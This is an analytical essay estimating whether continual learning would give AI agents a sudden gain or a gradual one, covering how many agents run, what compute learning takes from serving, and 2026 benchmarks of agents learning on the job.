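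Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare. When AI Impacts wrote its article, it had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases. Its search was unfinished, so the count is a minimum and only a rough guide to how often they happen. AI Impacts found the arguments for expecting such a jump around the arrival of AGI unconvincing, but regarded the question as open.

AI Impacts left out measures that start at zero. Its example was the number of scooters of a particular brand, which goes from none to one on the first day of production and so counts as infinitely many years of progress. The number of agents with human-like learning would jump in the same way when a provider released the first one. A useful measure, such as the amount of paid work that agents complete, needs a history. AI Impacts argued that if a new ability mattered, some older, broader measure would jump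 too.

AI is improving so fast that even a large sudden gain can equal only a few years of progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model completes half the time, in hours a skilled person would need. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives a doubling time for this length of about seven months over six years, and perhaps four to five months since 2024. If continual learning suddenly let agents handle tasks eight times as long, that would be three doublings, or 21 months of progress at the slower rate and 12 to 15 months at the faster one. Even at the slower rate, matching the chess jump of about five years would require tasks nearly 400 times as long, and a ten-year jump would require about 17 doublings, or tasks more than 100,000 times as long.

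## How many agents are running and what compute they leave for learning

People who expect a sudden gain often speak of millions of running agents. The phrase goes back at least to an essay by Dario Amodei, quoted in the LessWrong post *Counting AGIs*. Amodei expected that by about 2027 the computers a company uses to train a model could also run "millions of instances of it", each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He was forecasting what the hardware could support, not estimating how many agents are at work today, which depends on what one counts.

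### Users, sessions and running agents

OpenAI had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. This is its installed base, the people it can reach with an update. Someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who keeps several agents busy all week, and only a small fraction of users are getting a reply at any one moment.

A session is one conversation or task from start to finish, and it can stay open for hours while the model does nothing. According to the 01.me blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), tools such as ChatGPT and the code editor Cursor spend most of a session waiting for the user's next command. Coding agents also tend to work in short bursts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development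 but barely exist anywhere else*, Claude Code's median work step lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile step lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous October. One 45-minute step takes as much time as 60 median steps, so long steps make up a larger share of working time than of the step count.

Providers rarely publish the number of instances running at one moment. Anthropic has done so for its own staff's work, and CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic screened more than a billion agent decisions that month. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent averaged one decision roughly every 80 seconds, day and night, so the agents were busy. The 30,000 figure excludes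 agents that Anthropic's customers run.

Agents that persist for days are the hardest to count because they exist mostly as saved files. Suppose a bank keeps an agent on account reconciliation for a month. Each morning the software loads the agent's notes and history, runs it for 20 minutes and stops it again. The bank would count one agent all month, but the provider could serve 72 such agents, one after another, with a single running instance. Anthropic's 30,000 could be 30,000 long-lived agents or a constant stream of short-lived ones. An agent that returns to the same job every day would benefit far more from continual learning than one that runs once.

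### Estimating instances from tokens

It is possible to estimate how many instances are generating text at one moment from two numbers: the tokens a provider's models generate per day, *T*, and the tokens one instance generates per second, *v*. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the average number at work is

*N* = *T* / (86,400 × *v*).

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), a post by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of *T* for OpenAI of 19 trillion tokens a day in autumn 2025. It combines two estimates, one from chips and one from usage. The first estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ operations (basic arithmetic steps) a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second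 starts from ChatGPT, which sent perhaps 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that comes to 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter as much for OpenAI's API gives 20 trillion.

That is about 220 million tokens per second. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that each copy of GPT-4 produces ten words, or about 13 tokens, a second. At that speed, OpenAI would have had about 17 million instances generating text at an average moment. At 100 tokens a second, the number would be 2.2 million. Either way, OpenAI alone was probably running millions of instances in 2025.

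Most of those instances were presumably answering chat messages. OpenAI does not publish the share of tokens that agents produce, but if it was a tenth, to take an illustrative figure, between 220,000 and 1.7 million agents were generating text at once. Agents also wait for other software, such as a test run. If they spend half their time waiting, twice as many agents are in the middle of a task as are generating text.

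Newer token counts are easy to misread. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models, sorts its traffic into human, agent and mixed use. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* puts the seven-day average in August 2026 at 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for people. But more than 85% of the agents' tokens were cached, meaning that the model was rereading text it had already processed, which leaves at most 1.1 trillion new tokens. A call centre consultancy found that 96% of its own agents' input was reread text. Putting such counts into the formula as if the models had generated every token would make the fleet look many times larger than it is. The same problem weakens Denain and colleagues' comparison with Google, whose models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, because processed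 tokens can include text that the models only read.

### From tokens to workers

Denain and colleagues also estimated how many workers the tokens could replace. A person thinks at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens equal the work of 80 million people, if a token of GPT-5's output is worth as much as a token of human thought. They doubted that it was, so they made a second estimate using METR's software tasks. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

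Combining the two methods gives an estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. The estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

The hardware has grown since then. Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, expects the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold in 2026. With that growth, the central estimate would now be closer to 28 million digital workers, if each still used as many tokens. Capacity for running agents may have grown faster than computing capacity in general. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the world's AI chips could serve 4.6 times as much agent work in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, although their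 combined peak computing speed had grown only 2.6 times.

Li's measure estimates what the chips could do in theory. It assumes that each request carries 262,000 tokens of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones, so memory matters as much as arithmetic. In a test with the Kimi K3 model, Nvidia's GB300 chip reached only about half the calculated throughput, according to the Russian news article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch AI expects growth to slow because it doesn't expect Nvidia's next generation of chips to match the unusually large improvement of the latest one.

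Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used the projected 2025 to 2027 supply of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, to calculate how many chips manufacturers could make and how many agents each chip could run. Counting one continuously running session of a top model as one agent, they arrived at 33 to 171 million agents at once, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Because agents can work nights and weekends, Li and Bye equate this with the weekly hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

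These totals are the whole industry's capacity if every chip ran agents all the time. When Li and Bye estimated revenue, they assumed that only 20% of the computing would serve paying customers, and the same share here leaves 7 to 34 million agents. The spread between the cheaper and the more capable models also shows that the number of agents is a poor measure of capability, since a provider can run more agents by using a smaller model.

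The chips can therefore support millions of agents, and it is plausible that millions are running across all providers. But the published counts of running agents are far smaller, and the largest, Anthropic's, covers a single company's internal use.

### What learning takes from serving

Demand for AI chips continues to outstrip supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a provider has few idle chips to use for learning. If it moves a share *s* of its serving chips to learning, each remaining chip has to produce 1/(1 − *s*) times as much useful work to keep the fleet's total output unchanged. The agents must therefore become 11% more productive if learning takes 10% of the chips, 25% more productive if it takes 20%, and twice as productive if it takes 50%.

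When a provider moves chips from running agents to learning, it loses that capacity immediately, even if the agents have learned nothing yet. Users would notice slower replies, lower usage limits or higher prices.

A provider could instead take the chips from research. Denain and colleagues estimated that OpenAI used about 44% of its computing to run models, which leaves more than half for training and experiments. Users would lose nothing at first, but the next model might arrive later or be weaker. This may be worthwhile if learning from real work improves models faster than ordinary training does. Either choice is expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*, so a tenth of its capacity costs about $1 billion a quarter.

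### The human brain as a yardstick

No one knows how much compute good learning needs, but Greenblatt's comparison of a human lifetime (3 × 10²³ operations) with a coming training run (10²⁷) gives a rough idea. He concluded that AI systems would learn less efficiently than people.

His argument doesn't depend on the exact figure for the brain. Over 30 years, 3 × 10²³ operations is about 3 × 10¹⁴ per second. Denain and colleagues use 10¹⁵ per second, which would make the training run worth about 1,000 lifetimes instead of 3,000. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is already between 500 and 1,700 lifetimes. That much brain-like learning should have made current models far better than human experts at learning a new job, but they are not.

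Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, and the true number could be much higher than the estimate. A model also starts from random numbers, so part of its training compute goes on things that evolution has built into a child's brain before birth. Both points make people look more efficient in this comparison than they are, but they would have to account for a factor of several hundred to remove the gap.

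At 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a brain performs about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations in an eight-hour working day. OpenAI's total serving compute of 10²⁵ operations a day would cover 1.2 million such days. Denain and colleagues' central estimate was 7 million digital workers. If each of them had to spend as much compute on learning as a brain uses in a working day, learning alone would need about six times OpenAI's total serving compute.

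Providers can afford to run the agents now because they use little computing. On Greenblatt's figure, a person thinking at 380 words a minute uses about 3.6 × 10¹³ operations per token, between 60 and 360 times what Denain and colleagues assume for GPT-5. Unless someone finds a way to learn with less computing than a brain uses, a provider cannot afford human-like learning in each agent separately. It could afford to run the learning once and give the result to every agent.

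### Why providers serve many customers on the same weights

To generate a token, a chip reads the model's weights from memory and multiplies them by numbers that represent the text so far. Reading is much slower than multiplying. If a thousand requests use the same weights, the chip can read each weight once and use it a thousand times, which is called batching. With only one request, the chip reads just as much and spends most of its time waiting for memory.

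Patel estimates that the best batch for DeepSeek V3, an openly available model, is more than 2,400 requests at once. A separate calculation gives a similar size. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do roughly 300 multiplications in the time it takes to read a one-byte weight. If a model used all its weights for every token, multiplying would therefore take as long as reading at a batch of about 300. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights, but each token passes through only about 37 billion of them, or one in 18. Different requests use different weights, so the chips still have to read nearly all of them. The batch must therefore be about 18 times larger, or 5,400.

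When a batch is smaller than the best size, a chip's output falls roughly in proportion. A chip serving one request at a time would then produce less than 1/2,400 of its maximum output. Patel's figure of a 100-fold or greater penalty for a single user with separate weights is therefore cautious. Some caution is sensible because one person's agents can send several requests at once.

Long tasks also shrink the penalty for running separate copies of the weights. Each request has its own cache, a stored record of the text the model has read so far, which the chip reads for that request alone. When an agent carries hundreds of thousands of tokens, the cache can become a large part of the total data the chip reads, so sharing the weights saves less. Denain and colleagues note that memory speed typically limits text generation in long contexts. Patel's batch size therefore probably fits short chats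 better than long agent sessions. A separate copy of the weights for every small customer would still be very wasteful.

A large organisation could fill a batch by itself. Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents would fill 12 batches of 2,400 if they all generated text at once. A company with 200 programmers would rarely come close to filling one, and its demand would be uneven. *How many devs*, from the Belgian research centre imec, describes how coding requests fall to almost nothing overnight, dip at lunch and peak in the afternoon. The company still has to pay for enough chips to cover the peak all day. Imec cites published data in which chips serving companies' internal developer tools were busy only 15 to 22% of the time on average, which makes each token cost four to seven times as much as on fully used chips. A provider that serves thousands of companies in different time zones can even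 out the demand, but only if those companies share the same weights.

### What notes, add-on weights and shared updates cost

Written notes take the least compute at first. The 25 kilobytes that Claude Code loads from its notes folder are about 6,000 tokens, around 2% of the 262,000-token context in Li's calculation. The provider doesn't have to train anything, and every customer can use the same weights. But the agent has to read the notes in every session, which takes more compute as they get longer. If a firm wanted its agents to carry 2.5 megabytes of past cases, the notes would take up 600,000 tokens of every context window. Cached text takes far less compute to process than new text, but it occupies memory, which is already scarce.

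Changing a model's weights takes computing power, but the weights stay the same size however much text the model has absorbed into them, as the LessWrong post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out. This makes them attractive for a firm that uses the same large body of knowledge thousands of times a day.

Small add-on weights avoid most of the batching problem. Low-rank adaptation, the method Google offers its customers, keeps a large table of weights *W* fixed and gives each customer two thin tables, *A* and *B*. The model computes *Wx* + *A*(*Bx*), where *x* stands for the numbers passing through. Because all customers share *W*, the chip can still handle them in one batch and needs to add only each customer's small second term. If *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million weights, while *A* and *B* with a width of 16 together contain 320,000, or 0.32%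 as many.

In a batch of 2,400 requests from 2,400 customers, the chip has to read each customer's add-on separately. For DeepSeek V3, add-ons of 0.32% would add about 120 million weights per request and 280 billion for the batch, roughly 40% more reading than the shared weights alone require. Add-ons of 1% would more than double the reading. Both increases are far below a hundredfold penalty, but a small set of extra weights can hold only a limited amount. Patel makes his prediction about large organisations conditional on whether a company's knowledge fits into low-rank add-ons. If it does, small customers can have personal models cheaply, but if it requires changes to all the weights, only customers with a lot of traffic can.

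Of Google's two experimental designs, Titans changes only its added memory network during use, while Hope can change almost all of its weights in a session, which makes Hope much harder to serve to individual users. Both also have to compute the changes while they work. Titans keeps a running record of how to adjust its memory, and that record is as large as the memory itself. Customers may still pay for all this if the result is good enough. The LessWrong post compares the cost with the $200,000 or more that companies pay for one senior engineer.

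A shared update adds no compute to serving, because every request still uses the same weights, but training the update does take compute. If we take Davidson's 1% of the original training compute as an upper figure, an update to a model the size of Grok 4 would need 5 × 10²⁴ operations. By Denain and colleagues' estimate, OpenAI uses about that much in half a day of serving. A provider that made such an update once a week would use about 7% of its serving capacity, and its agents would have to become about 8% more productive to make up for it. A daily update would use half the capacity, and the agents would have to become twice as productive. These are high estimates, because training usually keeps chips busier than serving does and many updates would need less than 1%.

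But a shared update can include only lessons that the provider is allowed to use and that help more than one customer. If an agent learns how one laboratory prepares its slides, that knowledge belongs in the laboratory's own notes or add-on weights. At present costs, small customers would first get shared updates and text memory, perhaps with small add-on weights, and only the largest customers would get a full set of weights trained on their own work.

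## Whether the gain comes as one jump or builds up over time

A provider starts paying for continual learning as soon as it releases the ability, but the benefit may come much later. A garage that hires a mechanic with ten years' experience repairs more cars in the first week. If it instead hires an apprentice who learns unusually fast, repairs barely rise in the first week but increase month by month as the apprentice practises, and after two years the apprentice may be the better mechanic.

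An update to AI agents can bring a stock gain, which is available at release, or a flow gain, which builds up afterwards as agents gather experience. The ability to learn brings only a flow gain by itself, because agents have to do some work before they improve. A stock gain needs something that agents can use immediately, such as records of earlier work.

Forecasts of a sudden jump sometimes rely on gains that would build up gradually. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that solving continual learning could produce a "step change in general capability", but the reasons it gives are that models would accumulate skills over long tasks, learn from deployment and compound their improvements, all of which take time. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a cycle in which the provider updates a model with experience from serving users, then deploys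 the improved model to them. According to the paper, wider deployment would give the provider more to learn from. A large fleet of agents would therefore improve faster after release than a small one.

### A small model

Let *E* be the usable experience behind the agents, measured in months of work by the whole fleet at its present size. On the day of release, *E* equals *f* × *L*, where *L* is the stored record of past work, also in months, and *f* is the fraction of it that agents can learn from. After that, *E* grows each month by *a*, the rollout share, which is the fraction of the fleet's work done with the new ability switched on. After *t* months,

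*E* = *f* × *L* + *a* × *t*.

The output of a learning agent, compared with its output before the release, is

*g*(*E*) = (1 + *E*)^*b*.

The exponent *b* sets how strongly experience raises output. If it lies between 0 and 1, each extra month helps less than the one before. Only the share *a* of the fleet's work benefits, so the output of the whole fleet is

1 + *a* × (*g* − 1).

With the illustrative values *b* = 0.3 and *a* = 1, if agents can use none of the old records, *E* is zero at release and output doesn't change on the first day. Output then rises to 2^0.3, or 1.23 times the old level, after one month and 13^0.3, or 2.16 times, after twelve. If the provider has twelve months of records and agents can learn from a tenth of them, *E* starts at 1.2 and output on the first day is 1.27 times the old level.

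| Usable share of twelve months' records | First day | After one month | After twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.23 | 2.16 |
| One tenth | 1.27 | 1.42 | 2.22 |
| Half | 1.79 | 1.87 | 2.42 |
| All | 2.16 | 2.21 | 2.63 |

A tenth of a year's records is worth 1.2 months of new experience, so a fleet that has them is 27% ahead of one without them on the first day and less than 3% ahead a year later. New experience also adds the most at the beginning. Without any records, the first month adds 23% and the twelfth adds about 2%. A customer comparing the agents before the release with the agents three months later would find them 1.52 times as productive, and might well call that a jump.

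The rollout share affects output in two ways. If customers use the ability for only half the work, half as many agents improve, and they gather experience half as fast. Output after a year is then 1.40 times the old level instead of 2.16 times.

The model leaves out two things that would reduce the first-day gain. The first is that fleets grow quickly, so older records hold less work than the same length of time would at the fleet's present size. If a fleet grew fourfold during the year, as Epoch AI expects the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic to do in 2026, twelve months of records contain about 6.5 months of work at its present size. The first-day gain from a tenth of those records then falls from 1.27 to 1.16. The second is that learning uses chips that would otherwise serve customers. If it uses 10% of them and agents have no usable records, the fleet's output drops to 90% of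 its old level on the first day and takes about 13 days to recover. If it uses 20%, recovery takes nearly five weeks.

### Learning from stored work

The size of any first-day gain depends mostly on *f*, which is low when a model simply trains on its old transcripts. A model that trains on a large, unselected sample of its own output should hardly change, because it already gives that output the right probabilities. Someone has to find the parts worth learning, and most workplaces do not mark an agent's sessions as successes or failures.

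In *AgentBrew*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion weights, explore the code-sharing site GitHub, the team document app Notion and the database PostgreSQL. The model made up tasks and attempted them, and the researchers kept the transcripts without checking whether it had succeeded. Ordinary training on these transcripts raised the share of test tasks the model completed from 9.5% to 10.3%. Training instead on only the transcripts that a language model judged successful raised it to 12.3%.

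The researchers' own method reached 18.2%. A language model first reads each transcript and writes a new instruction that matches what the agent achieved. If the agent tried to reorganise a project's documents and managed only to rename two pages, the transcript becomes an example of how to rename pages. The method then gives each action a credit, based on how surprising the new instruction is to a language model that has read the transcript up to that point:

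credit = surprise before the action − surprise after it.

Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the instruction. Once the model has seen a page renamed, an instruction to rename pages becomes much easier to guess, so that action gets a large credit. A failed command usually gets almost none. Actions with more credit are weighted more heavily in training.

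The result suggests that models could learn several times more from old transcripts than they do through ordinary training. Still, the trained model failed more than four out of five test tasks, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best commercial model in the comparison, completed 57.1%. The transcripts also came from tasks the agent had set itself. Customers' sessions are messier, though they contain complaints and corrections that might make them easier to learn from.

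Records of good human work are more promising. *Grounded in Reality* (2025), from Alibaba, used stored conversations in which human experts questioned people to find out what they needed. The researchers used the rest of each conversation to work out what the expert had been trying to learn, then scored the model on which question it asked at each turn and when it stopped asking. Alibaba put the model into a large live service and reported that it did better than human experts in the company's own evaluations. A firm with years of records from skilled staff could perhaps get a similar benefit on the first day.

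In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt said he thought simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would solve the podcast tasks Patel complained about, but that companies had not made this easy to use. If he is right, an update that automated the training could help a customer like Patel immediately, because his editors' finished transcripts already show what he wants.

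Most agents' records are less useful, partly because the cause of a failure is hard to find in them. According to *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026), an agent that fails at step 15 may have made the bad decision at step 3. A record also covers only the actions the agent took, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In programming, developers get around this by having a thousand copies of an agent attempt the same problem in identical copies of the software. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel points out that they cannot do the same with a court case or an election. The usable fraction of records is therefore probably higher for coding sessions than for negotiations.

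Records also go out of date as models change. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Cursor tries to use only data from the version users currently have, because older data would make training harder and more likely to reinforce a habit past the point where it helps. A year-old transcript may therefore teach a new model to avoid mistakes it no longer makes. Information in the transcript about the customer, such as how a firm wants its reports laid out, should stay useful for longer.

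### Skills that agents lose when a session ends

Agents often work better at the end of a long session than at the beginning, as Patel found when a model picked up his style. If agents could keep these improvements, they would start each session at the level they now reach only by the end.

The gain would build up quickly after the update rather than arrive in one jump, because most of what deployed agents learned in past sessions no longer exists. All that remains of the skill an agent built up in a session last spring is the transcript, if someone saved it. After the update, the agent would have to learn Patel's preferences again, but it would then keep them. The gain would arrive within days for a short, repetitive task and take longer for a job with many parts.

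A provider could recover some of the lost skill from saved sessions with on-policy self-distillation, a method the Dwarkesh Podcast essay explains. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the whole session in its context window. A second copy attempts a task without the session, and training adjusts its weights so that its prediction for each next word moves closer to the teacher's. Nobody has to check whether the task succeeded, as long as the teacher learned the right things in the session. The method works badly after the second copy makes a mistake, because the rest of the attempt follows from that mistake and the teacher's predictions no longer help much. Patel thinks having the teacher rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards would fix this.

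The more basic difficulty is that changing weights takes far more data than learning within a session. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits as a programmer types, learns from more than 400 million requests a day, all of which train it on the same task of predicting which edits users will accept. A human colleague could learn plenty from one person's session, but Patel argues that it is too little to train a model. He compares context and weight storage in Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. It stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context window, but its weights have room for only about 0.075 bits per token of training text, some 35 million times less. Moving a session into the weights therefore means discarding almost all of it and choosing well what to keep.

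Better use of existing notes is a simpler route to a first-day gain. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that agents' notes work poorly because models are still bad at writing and using them. To write a good note, a model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy will not, and guess how that copy will react to reading it. Some models also treat every note as important. Kimi K2.5, for example, tends to bring up stored facts that are irrelevant to the question. A new version that handled notes better would get more out of the files that customers' agents have already written, and could do so in its first session.

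That gain is limited by what the older model wrote down. Patel found that Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. A better model can recover that reason only if someone kept the full transcript.

### Periodic retraining

Providers already release new models every few months and can train them on what earlier ones did. One view is that deployed agents therefore benefit from fleet experience anyway, and continual learning only shortens the delay. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives the example of a model with a context window of one million tokens that reserves half of it for the current task. The model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes about each, so the notes fill the other half after 50 days. By then the provider has released a better model, which takes over the notes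 and condenses them. The paper argues that if this cycle took a day or an hour instead of 50 days, it would be functionally the same as continual learning.

The small model gives an idea of how much this objection matters. Suppose a provider already collects all the usable experience of its fleet and trains a new version on it every three months. On average, customers' agents would lack the latest month and a half of experience. After a year, their output would be about 2.08 times the original level, compared with 2.16 if they learned without delay. Removing the delay would add only about 4%, because the provider was already getting most of the benefit.

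Providers now collect far less than that. Patel points out that the computing a laboratory uses to run models for users does almost nothing to improve them, even though deployment is where a developer can find out what organisations need and what mistakes its models make. Privacy promises, such as OpenAI's on data from its API, also keep many sessions out of training. Continual learning would therefore add more for a provider that learns less from its deployed agents today.

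Cursor has already removed most of the delay for its own models. Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current Composer, turn the users' reactions into rewards, adjust the weights, test the result and release it. This takes about five hours. For Tab, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather the data for the next one. In a comparison between versions of Composer, this training raised the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28%, which is a useful improvement to a product but far from a jump. However, Composer learns general habits this way, so the result doesn't show how much an agent would gain from learning an individual customer's project.

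*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, a short blog post, answers the retraining objection by distinguishing continual learning from regular retraining. In its example, Anthropic adds successful Claude Code sessions to the training of a new model every month. The models would become very strong programmers but would still lack a lasting record of the particular situation they were in. For instance, a monthly model might know more about moving a company's data to a new system without knowing that this company is halfway through such a move and that two of the tables failed on Tuesday.

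*Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests tracking the failed tables in notes, and argues that notes and documents can hold everything an agent needs to know about one company. If so, continual learning would add little to retraining and notes. Otherwise, it would give agents a gain that retraining cannot match, but each agent would have to build up that gain in its own job, starting from whatever records the customer had.

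Delay also does more harm where the work keeps changing. An agent that sets hotel prices probably loses more from a three-month delay than one that checks contracts against a stable law. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, criticise the common practice of deploying a fixed agent and retraining it only after its performance drops. They argue, without testing it experimentally, that the best deployed agents never stop adapting, because the conditions they work in shift after release.

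### Weekly training, daily training and the case for a jump

Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* describes weekly and then daily rounds of training, which shorten the delay in stages. With the same illustrative numbers, moving from a three-month cycle to a weekly one raises output after a year from 2.08 to 2.15 times the original level, and moving to daily rounds raises it to 2.16. Hardly anyone would notice the final step from daily rounds to true continual learning.

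But the learning methods in the scenario also improve, and a better method could produce a jump. Suppose that after a year of learning a provider finds a method that raises *b* from 0.3 to 0.4. If it kept the raw records and can afford to process them again, it can apply the new method to all twelve months at once. Output then rises from 2.16 to 2.79 times the original level in one release, an increase of 29%. A sudden gain may therefore be more likely with the second or third version of continual learning than with the first, because by then agents will have accumulated experience that the earlier method used badly.

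The process is harder to compress in the scenario Patel describes for late 2027. An agent works alongside someone for a week and receives a thumbs up or thumbs down. If the work was good, the provider trains what the agent learned into the base model, which can then handle slightly different tasks and learn from those in the next round. An agent has to be competent enough at a job to get useful experience from it, so each round depends on the one before, and a provider could not run them all on release day, however many agents it had.

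A learner that needed as few examples as a person would raise both the usable fraction of old records and the benefit from each month of new ones. Greenblatt thought such a learner would bring strong results immediately. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) explains how it might arrive. AI systems in a data centre could become extremely good at AI research and design a highly efficient way of learning. This method would probably work outside the data centre too, because learning methods carry over to new fields much better than trained models do. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same training method, applied to Go, produced a network that mastered it.

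Forethought still expects a period of buildup. It estimates that AI systems could master most jobs using data as messy as what people learn from, and that gathering this data might take a few months. It also expects AI systems to be worse than people at learning from few examples when the rapid progress begins. They would then depend heavily on the millions of texts that people have written about existing techniques, and people won't have written any about the techniques that the AI systems invent.

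Practice in simulation could remove even those months. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, probably beats a novice human at an unfamiliar Atari game after both have played it for two hours, because it plays dozens of imagined games for each step of the real one. Patel suggests that an agent could likewise build a simulation of its workplace and rehearse there. He calls the idea much more speculative than self-distillation, since a workplace is far harder to simulate than a game, and the practice would use enormous amounts of computing. If it worked, a provider could run the practice before the release, so agents would start with months of experience. The provider would need detailed records of each workplace to build the simulations, so only customers who had kept such records and agreed to share them would see the jump.

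## How much agents have been shown to learn from deployment

With an exponent of 0.3, agents would take about nine months to double their output. That exponent was illustrative, and researchers have just begun to measure the real pace. Their 2026 results range from almost no improvement to nearly three times the starting score. Agents improved most when the same kind of work recurred, and least when the work changed, because new lessons pushed out old ones.

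### How researchers test for learning

In most benchmarks for AI agents, the agent starts each task with no memory of the others, so these benchmarks can't measure whether it gets better with practice. To measure improvement, researchers put the tasks in a fixed order and let the agent keep something from each. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), for example, has five streams of 100 subtasks, sorted by difficulty and by how useful a skill from one would be in later ones. After each subtask, the agent receives feedback and may write or revise instructions for itself. Other streams consist of software repairs, forecasts of world events and, in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), machine-learning experiments that the agent plans and runs.

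An agent's score may rise over a series of tasks only because the later tasks are easier. Researchers therefore also run the same agent on the same tasks without any memory of earlier ones, and count only the difference as learning. ContinualSkillBench makes this comparison. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) makes a similar one in unfamiliar environments, comparing several ways of keeping notes with a version of the agent that discards everything between attempts.

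An agent might also get better at this week's work by getting worse at last week's. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues, who did the work at Google DeepMind, checked for this by stopping at intervals and testing the agent on new examples of every kind of task. Let *A*(*t*, *k*) be the percentage of test tasks of kind *k* that the agent completes after practising on *t* tasks. If practice on kind *k* ends at task *e* and the whole stream ends at task *T*, then

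learned = *A*(*e*, *k*) − *A*(0, *k*)

forgotten = *A*(*e*, *k*) − *A*(*T*, *k*)

where a negative value for forgetting counts as zero. In one stream, the agent completed 53.8% of a certain kind of task before practice, 69.3% after practising on 50 of them, and 56.3% after practising on 50 tasks of another kind. It had learned 15.5 points and forgotten 13.0, so it kept only 2.5.

### A realistic exam without a fresh start

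*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 120 realistic jobs written by more than 50 professionals, each with five successive assignments. In one job, the agent works for a team whose chips contain an old version of an open-source processor. It finds out which later bug fixes affect those chips, measures one of the bugs, adapts the fixes to the old version, prepares evidence for a security review and then writes a notice for customers. The agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and to pass it must meet every item on a checklist that averages 27 items.

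The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and agent software. The models' weights stayed fixed, but the agents could carry notes over from one job to the next. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the 600 assignments when it could submit only once. When it could also see which part of the checklist it had failed and try again, it passed 47.7% and finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 jobs. Across the 17 combinations, feedback and a second try added a median of 5.3 percentage points.

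Those 5.3 points do not measure learning, because a second try would help even an agent that remembered nothing afterwards. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the benefit of the notes would take a separate run in which the agent starts every job from its initial state. Progress within a job isn't clear evidence of learning either. With retries, the agent passed the second assignment in a median of 55% of the jobs where it had passed the first, and the fifth in 80% of the jobs where it had passed the fourth. But by the fifth assignment, only the jobs that the agent found easiest were left.

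Success on the exam depended a lot on the software around the model. Six models ran in two agent programs, and with retries they passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. That gap is about twice the median gain from feedback. The programs differ in how they keep and reuse notes, but probably in other ways too, so better note-taking may explain only part of the gap. Still, a provider with a poor agent program could raise its agents' success considerably with an ordinary software update.

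### Notes when the same work returns

The clearest gains from written notes come from *Learning on the Job*, in which Valentin Tablan and two colleagues at The Memory Company tested their own memory system. Their agent serves a fictional bank's customers, who are played by another model, and has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. It completes a task only if the bank's records end up exactly right. Leading models complete about 25% of these tasks, and no more than about 40% even when researchers give them the relevant documents.

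The agent attempted 97 tasks in four rounds, trying every task once per round. One version kept no notes but could search the policy documents. A second version found out after each conversation only whether it had succeeded, and then wrote itself a rule. A third version also saw the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Each rule described a situation and what to do in it, such as which card to recommend when a frequent traveller wants cash back and no annual fee. The agent searched these rules in later conversations.

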